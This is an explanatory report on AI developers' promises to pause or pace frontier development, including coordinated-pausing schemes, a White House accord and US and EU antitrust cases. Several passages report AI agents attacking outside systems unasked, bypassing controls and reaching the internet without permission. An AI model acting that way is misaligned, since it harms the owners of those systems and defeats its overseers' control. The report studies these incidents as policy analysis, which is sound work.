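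- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

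Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, since Anthropic would have held back under the old policy but can now proceed. This will be the usual case, because developers see little of each other's unreleased work. Clear leads are also uncommon, given how close the top developers' scores are.

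In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself against them. In an April update, it made explicit that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, though every company had that freedom before it promised anything.

Critics agreed more about the damage done by dropping the old policy than about whether it had been any good. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes later agreements between companies, or with governments, harder to trust. He still prefers openly changing the policy to quietly breaking it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.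 Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for doing so.

According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits justifies one small step after another. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to accept it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also thought that Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation if that is the only remedy for a collective action problem.

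### A plan for pausing together

A scheme that tried to solve the problem Anthropic described had existed since September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that one developer's failed safety test should stop work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
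3. The other developers are told, and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The scheme lets all developers keep working until a test finds dangerous capabilities, unlike a general moratorium. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

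| Version | Who monitors the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator |

The 2023 paper "Coordinated Pausing" ranks voluntary pausing last, since a single developer that ignores public pressure might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract between developers to pause is better, but a developer might break it and pay the penalty if it would gain more by racing. The paper considers a mutual auditor close to the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept.

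Alaga and Schuett list several serious obstacles. Nobody had defined how dangerous a result would have to be to trigger a pause, or which models count as "similar". Developers could lose billions of dollars in a pause, so they might not give an auditor that much power over them. If different auditors worked for different companies, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private, since they might need to restrict access later. Some tests could themselves be dangerous, because the tester has to draw out the harmful behaviour. Antitrust law might also forbid the agreement, although Alaga and Schuett suspected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem.

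Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests is another obstacle, because the scheme needs a test that a model clearly passes or fails. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That statement was easy to agree with because each expert could decide what "sufficiently" meant. If a test result is ambiguous, the company that would lose most from a pause has a strong reason to dispute it, and so do its rivals. No group of developers had adopted the scheme by early 2026.

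### What the Frontier Model Forum coordinates

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, was the natural organization to run such a scheme. Alaga and Schuett suggested that it require members to commit to pausing. The Forum hasn't done so.

The Forum's work is more modest. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a fund for independent safety research, joint policy statements and a voluntary agreement between members, announced in March 2025, to share information. Few details of how the sharing works are public. The members have no agreement on release dates, limits to training or a common threshold for stopping. Felstead lists Amazon and Meta as members alongside the four founders, but not xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

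Information-sharing could still support a later agreement if it helped firms detect a breach sooner. But an agreement on pace would require information about how far along each company's next model is, and a company can warn others about a way of misusing its current model without revealing that. Felstead expects deeper arrangements to come from direct dealings between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tried such a direct arrangement in 2025, when they tested each other's models for safety problems.

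### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having staff and outside testers test their models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do. None of the eight was a promise to slow down, although testing takes some time.

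The pledge that 16 companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went much further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Besides the leading American companies, the signatories included Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

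The companies made a shared promise in Seoul to pause, but each chose its own thresholds, and no government could penalise a breach. Anthropic's 2026 policy seems hard to reconcile with that promise, although a company that sets its own thresholds can always choose ones it hasn't reached.

To assess how well companies kept these pledges, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani in 2025 scored the public disclosures of 16 signatories against the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scheme counts only public evidence, it measures openness better than safety, and a company with excellent security that it never describes would also score zero.

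Late in 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and one of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear capability threshold for pausing development. The criteria were demanding for documents that were mostly a year or two old, and a weak document doesn't prove careless conduct. But companies that signed the Seoul pledge had agreed to set thresholds of roughly this kind.

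Developers have faced few consequences so far for breaking their pledges. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published safety information about the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the model stayed on sale.

### What passed into law

If these promises were meant to make a company stop, they have mostly failed. OpenAI has not used its charter clause, Anthropic withdrew its commitment before it required a pause, and each signatory to the Seoul pledge decides when the pledge applies. No company had clearly reached the point at which it had promised to pause, so arguably none broke its promise. That defence is weaker for Anthropic, because its staff had used the promise to reassure people who doubted that the company should be in the race.

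The promises did better as trials of new safety practices. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require or expect frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy. It has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also treat the company frameworks as a foundation for the laws. OpenAI has since published a separate document on how its existing practices meet the Californian and European rules. Legislators could more easily require what the largest companies were already doing, since those companies could hardly call it impossible.

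The laws that followed the companies' promises are much weaker on pausing than on disclosure. Publishing a framework and reporting on a model's risks took a company little more than staff time, and both practices spread from firm to firm and then into law. California's act does not require developers to stop training at a given level of capability. Under the European code, developers are expected to hold back models whose risks they find unacceptable, but they propose the criteria themselves.

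## The 2026 call to slow down and what it produced

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. In June it proposed creating an option to pause frontier development. Creating an option is less demanding for a company than pausing, but it still takes preparation. Developers would have to agree on what should trigger a stop and have a way to check that everyone had stopped.

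On 28 July, staff at the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta backed it. Much of the alarm came from that month's Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Employees don't decide when a training run starts, but they are expensive to replace, and management knew they were uneasy. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told an all-hands meeting shortly before 11 September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. By then OpenAI was dealing with resignations and with public warnings from former researchers.

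### Amodei's three steps

The call that got the most attention came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over the internet within six to twelve months by hijacking huge numbers of computers.

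Amodei also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers learned little from studying them about the dangers of later models. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers "an extra year or two" for that work before models became critically capable.

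His plan had three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier developer admits outside evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and assess its training methods as well as its finished models | Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Nobody |
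| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones | Nobody |

The only binding step does not slow development, because Anthropic could admit the evaluators and still train its next model as fast as before. The evaluators are valuable because they make the second step, an agreement on pace, possible. Such an agreement is worth little if a developer can break it for months before its rivals find out. Antitrust law is an obstacle to that agreement, and is the subject of both a request for a waiver and a lawsuit against AI companies.

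Amodei himself says that the second step also has a limit, because Chinese projects will overtake democratic countries that slow down by more than their lead over China. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's later essay, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei puts this lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. The second step could therefore gain a year at most, and perhaps only half of that. More time would require an agreement with China or measures that slow China down, such as the chip export controls that Amodei also supports.

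### The replies

Three rivals responded to Amodei's essay the day it was published, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which surprised many people who follow the industry. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented.

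None of the three replies Berkowitz quotes contained a date, a limit or the name of a model the company would hold back. Like the remarks by Hassabis and Amodei in January, they committed the speakers to very little.

Altman announced one decision with a financial cost. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. By the end of the month, however, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

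### The response from Washington

President Trump rejected the call. Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation on AI safety.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote late on 12 September that if they didn't, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

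Refusing Sacks's challenge would not show whether a developer is sincere. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down still races if it can't count on the others to do the same. Accepting the challenge would be stronger evidence, because a developer that slows down alone risks falling behind.

Anthropic accepted part of the challenge on 30 November, after the midterm elections, so the move was probably not an election stunt. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because Amodei announced Anthropic's own steps in the same essay where he set out the legislation he wanted.

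### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball calls the same pledge the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

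The accord is about a page long. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), it commits the signatories to the view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's second step, in which companies would accept limits together because accepting them alone would put any one company at too great a disadvantage.

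Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
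2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The four layers address how carefully a company works but not its speed, so a developer could pass every audit while training its next model as quickly as its chip supply allows.

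The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They added some in December, but none concerns the pace of development. The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act when someone uses a model for harm, which is different from penalizing a company that skips an audit.

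Much of the accord also described what companies were already doing. Deutscher points out that the leading developers had internal controls before they signed, and that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed one of these controls, which was meant to keep it off the web. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee. The outside audit could add more if the auditor is competent and free to report unfavorable findings.

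Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" here and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. The concern is still reasonable, because the accord calls for the companies to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, and they may end up writing the standards that their own auditors apply.

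Those meetings are the part of the accord closest to coordination. They give six competitors a regular occasion to discuss safety with the government's approval, and could lead to a later agreement on pace. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Sacks was more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law but doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

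On the day of the signing, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI had slowed some of its training before Amodei wrote his essay. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

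The slowdown affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy, while it tightened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, though smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety.

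OpenAI had pledged to pause development at the "Critical" tier, so the August pause is probably the closest any developer has come to carrying out such a pledge. OpenAI had still launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, only 24 days after the announcement. Customers were using it so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A developer short of computing power gives up less by postponing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers instead. That may have made the pause easier, though OpenAI gave safety as its reason.

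Another pause followed in September, the second in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the cause a little differently, as an internal model that got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

Both pauses were responses to a fault, like a factory stopping its production line after an accident and restarting it once managers are satisfied with the repair. Such pauses are useful, and the company gives something up to make them. But they aren't quite what the staff statement or Amodei's essay called for, which was pacing that would hold speed down even when nothing had visibly gone wrong. The August pause also came before the essay, so the essay can't have caused it.

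### Anthropic's November steps

By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised in September. On 30 November he announced three further forms of restraint:

- Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Staff could still use it for safety and security work.
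- Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers.

The first of these slows development, the second limits internal use and the third delays release. News coverage sometimes conflated them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had pushed back the training of a model, although the headline refers to a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, covers the separate hold on releases. Neither affects the models already on sale, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, states this explicitly for the training delay.

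Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. These moves may slow the company more than the waiting period does, because researchers who leave a project for months take their experience with them. Anthropic also put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

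Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If so, this was more fully a case of pacing than OpenAI's pauses were. It also seems to go further than Anthropic's February policy, which required a delay only if the company had a clear lead or its closest competitors had contained the risk. In mid-November, Anthropic's best released model was only narrowly ahead on public tests, although its unreleased models may have been further ahead.

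Losing six weeks matters in this race because, as Amodei points out, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The 14-day wait costs much less, because Anthropic can carry on its research with the previous model in the meantime. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. Then a wait of w days sets research back by

w(1 − 1/s) days.

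If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by a little over one day. The setback is about five days if the model makes research 50% faster, and about nine if it triples the speed. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and more as recursive self-improvement takes hold, which is when Amodei wants a speed limit. These estimates leave out safety checks that might have kept the new model out of use for some of those days anyway. He proposes a much longer wait as law, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

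Outsiders can't see whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days, since everything happens on its own computers. Embedded evaluators might be able to, if their access covers records of which models the researchers use. Anthropic also decides which of its models "advances the frontier". Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could end them at any time without breaking its word.

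Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because there had also been rumours over the weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have expected new laws to favour Anthropic, or may have thought that six weeks didn't matter much.

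On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would presumably accept such limits only if its competitors did too.

### Whether releases slowed

If the call slowed the release of strong models, it isn't visible in what customers could use that autumn. The main models that Artificial Analysis scored between 12 September and early December include these:

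| Developer | Model | When it appeared in the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October, before Moonshot published the weights |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Between 27 October and mid-November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | By mid-November |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | By mid-November |

On 27 October the highest score on the index was 58. About three weeks later, four models from three developers had beaten it. All three developers belong to companies whose leaders had endorsed a slower pace in September.

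OpenAI's release schedule shows no sign of a slowdown either. It launched GPT-6 Astra between 18 August and 11 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, a gap of nine to thirteen weeks. That is at the fast end of the usual two and a half to five months, though 6.2 may have been a smaller step than most.

The comparison is weak evidence of how fast development was going. Companies had probably begun training many of these models before September, and a decision to train more slowly would affect releases only months later. OpenAI's suspended run and Anthropic's January start might produce a gap in releases in 2027. Companies might have released more models that autumn without the call, but there is no way to check. The table is also incomplete. Segreto counted 23 flagship releases in the first half of 2026, a rate that would give about 11 in these twelve weeks, but his count covered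 seven developers, and the table covers only prominent models on one index.

The timing at Anthropic is more informative, because the company began holding back new releases about two weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 took first place. A company gives up less by delaying its next model when its current one is already the best on the market.

### Evaluators without penalties

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes the one step Anthropic committed to in September. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those banks to accept supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Without that force, he argues, a company will capture the evaluators inside it.

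Karpf's argument is about pay. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work beside its employees, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

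Amodei concedes much of this. His September essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's step, and by November he wanted embedded evaluators written into law. Whether voluntary evaluators do any good in the meantime remains disputed. Karpf fears that they lend credibility to a company that can send them away. But METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and Amodei drew on it when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". So an outside evaluator can publish findings that embarrass a developer, though this is harder for evaluators who share the company's office and need its permission to stay.

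A legal requirement would solve only part of Karpf's problem. It would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators, and a levy on all developers could pay them without making any one company their client. But government evaluators would still earn far less than the developers' employees.

### Asking for a slowdown while racing

Other critics object more to Anthropic's position in the race than to its safeguards. Mowshowitz considers even the best practice that Anthropic offers its rivals to copy "woefully inadequate", so he thinks a race to adopt it doesn't justify a faster race to superintelligence. He also says that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the "race to the top" still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Resolving the disagreement would require knowing how much influence Anthropic would lose by dropping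 back and how much it speeds up other developers by staying in front, and nobody has measured either.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. On the day of the debut, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

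The share sale raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Karpf had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The criticism has some merit, because public shareholders will expect growth and the money can buy a lot of computing power. Anthropic did warn investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

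Nolan presents the waiting period as an attempt to address some of these concerns. Amodei replies more broadly that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. His critics have little reason to rely on that, since the company would be judging its own case, as it did when it rewrote its policy in February.

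January offers a better test of whether Anthropic will hold back at a competitive disadvantage. The company has said that it may extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Doing so after a rival had taken the lead would be strong evidence that it will, but starting on time would prove little, since the work might be finished.

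## Antitrust law: the carmakers' case and the suit against AI companies

Anthropic can postpone a training run on its own without breaking antitrust law. If it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would wait, a court might treat them as a cartel. Anthropic came close to inviting such a deal in June 2026, when it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against such a deal.

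### What counts as an illegal agreement

The main US antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so it applies only when at least two parties have made an agreement. A company that holds back a product on its own doesn't violate this section, even if its customers end up just as badly off. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing. Plaintiffs can prove it with circumstantial evidence, but they must show that competitors reached an understanding and didn't merely watch each other and act alike.

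Courts then judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, or automatically, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the court won't consider arguments that it did no harm or had a good purpose, because these agreements are so rarely harmless that examining each one isn't worth the time.

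An agreement to stop training or releasing models looks a lot like a limit on output. Developers could still ask a court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, because a sports league has nothing to sell unless its members agree on some rules. It still struck down the limits. The comparison doesn't help AI developers much, since each can sell a model without agreeing on anything with the others. They might do better to argue that a pause triggered by a failed safety test is new to the courts, because judges sometimes hesitate to automatically condemn unfamiliar kinds of agreements.

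The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead examined the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described. Voluntary pausing is fairly safe because each developer decides alone. A legally required pause is also safe because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. A contract between developers to pause is the riskiest and might be illegal per se.

The fourth version, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is harder to judge. Felstead thinks separate contracts would help, especially if the tests were objective and left the auditor no discretion, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us used a similar structure, getting separate promises from toy makers not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each toy maker promised on the understanding that its rivals would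 do the same, and in 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other.

In a race, a pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it in advance, notify each other of failed tests, check on each other and punish cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be legally safer, but rivals would have less reason to trust it.

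The Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, with prison sentences of up to ten years for individuals. The department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all bring civil cases. Customers can also sue, and those who win get treble damages, or three times what they lost. A friendly administration in Washington therefore can't protect developers just by deciding not to sue them.

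Illegality also gives developers another reason to defect from a secret pause. The Justice Department offers leniency to the first cartel member that confesses, so a developer that regretted joining could report the pause and escape prosecution while its rivals faced charges. This makes a secret pause less stable than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would suggest.

### Why safety is a weak defence

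Even under the rule of reason, developers might not be allowed to argue that a pause makes the world safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

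The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry can't defend itself by arguing that competition in its own market is bad for the public. It did so without finding that shoddy engineering was harmless. The rule of reason considers an agreement's effects on competition, and public safety doesn't count for or against the agreement. An AI developer that defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

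Developers could try two arguments to get around this, though neither is certain to work. They could treat safety as a matter of product quality, arguing that business customers can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, so common testing rules make the market work better. This argument supports a shared test much better than a shared delay. They could also argue that AI is different in kind. Felstead notes that its worst risks would be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger. A company's chief lawyer would still have to decide whether to risk years of litigation over either argument.

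### American carmakers and smog

Two cases about cars show why courts and regulators distrust competitors who offer to deal with a public danger together. Without those examples, the rule from the engineers' case might seem to put competition above people's lives.

In the 1950s, as smog worsened in Los Angeles, the American carmakers announced that they would work together on pollution controls. From 1955 they shared their patents in this field without charging royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the trade association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and that the patent sharing, which could have spread good ideas faster, had instead slowed their spread.

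According to the department, the companies had agreed that none of them would install a device before the others or seek publicity for its own progress. It described three delays:

- The companies could have fitted a device that recycles fumes from the crankcase to all 1962 models, but agreed to wait until the 1963 models outside California.
- They then agreed to delay an improvement to that device.
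- In early 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls would not be possible before the 1967 models, although they could have been ready for 1966.

Events in California soon tested the last of these claims. In June 1964 the state approved four exhaust devices from independent manufacturers, and under state law this approval made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own systems.

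The case never went to trial. In October 1969 a court approved a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. They agreed not to restrain competition over pollution controls, to license the shared patents to others without royalties, and to accept limits on joint statements to regulators. Although no court tested the evidence, the 1966 models are good reason to doubt that the companies had been working as fast as they could.

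### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

The European case is better established, because the companies admitted what they had done. Modern diesel cars can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A bigger tank lets a car inject more AdBlue between refills, and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it also takes up space and costs money.

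Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings where they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks, how far a car should go between refills and average AdBlue consumption. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, concluded that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. EU law expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development". The Commission did not have to show that the cars broke emissions limits, and the case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

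| Company | Fine |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen group | About €502 million |
| BMW | About €373 million |
| Daimler | Nothing, because it revealed the cartel (it would otherwise have paid about €727 million) |

The fines came to €875 million. The Commission reduced them because it had never before punished a cartel that was only about technical development.

The Commission considered some of the companies' other discussions harmless, such as those about a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck, quality standards for the fluid, and joint work on dosing software. These helped the technology work, while the agreement on tank sizes limited how good any company's car would be.

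AI developers could reply that their situation is the reverse of these cases, because the carmakers held back a safety feature, while a pause would hold back a dangerous technology. This difference is real but hard to write into a rule, because in both cases competitors agree to make progress more slowly than they could. Capability is also hard to separate from safety. A more capable model may be better at finding security flaws before criminals do, so delaying it could harm some people as well as protect others.

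The cases are a more direct warning about shared safety standards. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed on a common set of tests. The agreement would set a minimum if each company could still run further tests, advertise them and use them to win customers. If the companies also agreed not to go beyond the common set, they would be doing what the German carmakers did with AdBlue tanks. Outsiders could easily mistake one agreement for the other, because both would look in public like a joint commitment to safety.

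### The class action of September 2026

Six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, customers sued four developers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that lawyers filed the suit on 18 September in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

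The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that a slowdown would make the subscriptions worth less. Someone who pays $20 a month expects the model to keep improving. If rivals agree to improve their models more slowly and keep charging the same, the customer gets less for the money, much as if the price had gone up.

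The plaintiffs allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed agreement within hours. They also cite the July statement by staff at the leading companies, which referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing privately on restraint, a "shortcut" they call illegal. They accept that any company may slow down by itself for safety, and they don't object if the companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, went further and argued that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. Someone who fears AI can therefore support the suit, on the theory that a private pact would replace stronger public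 rules.

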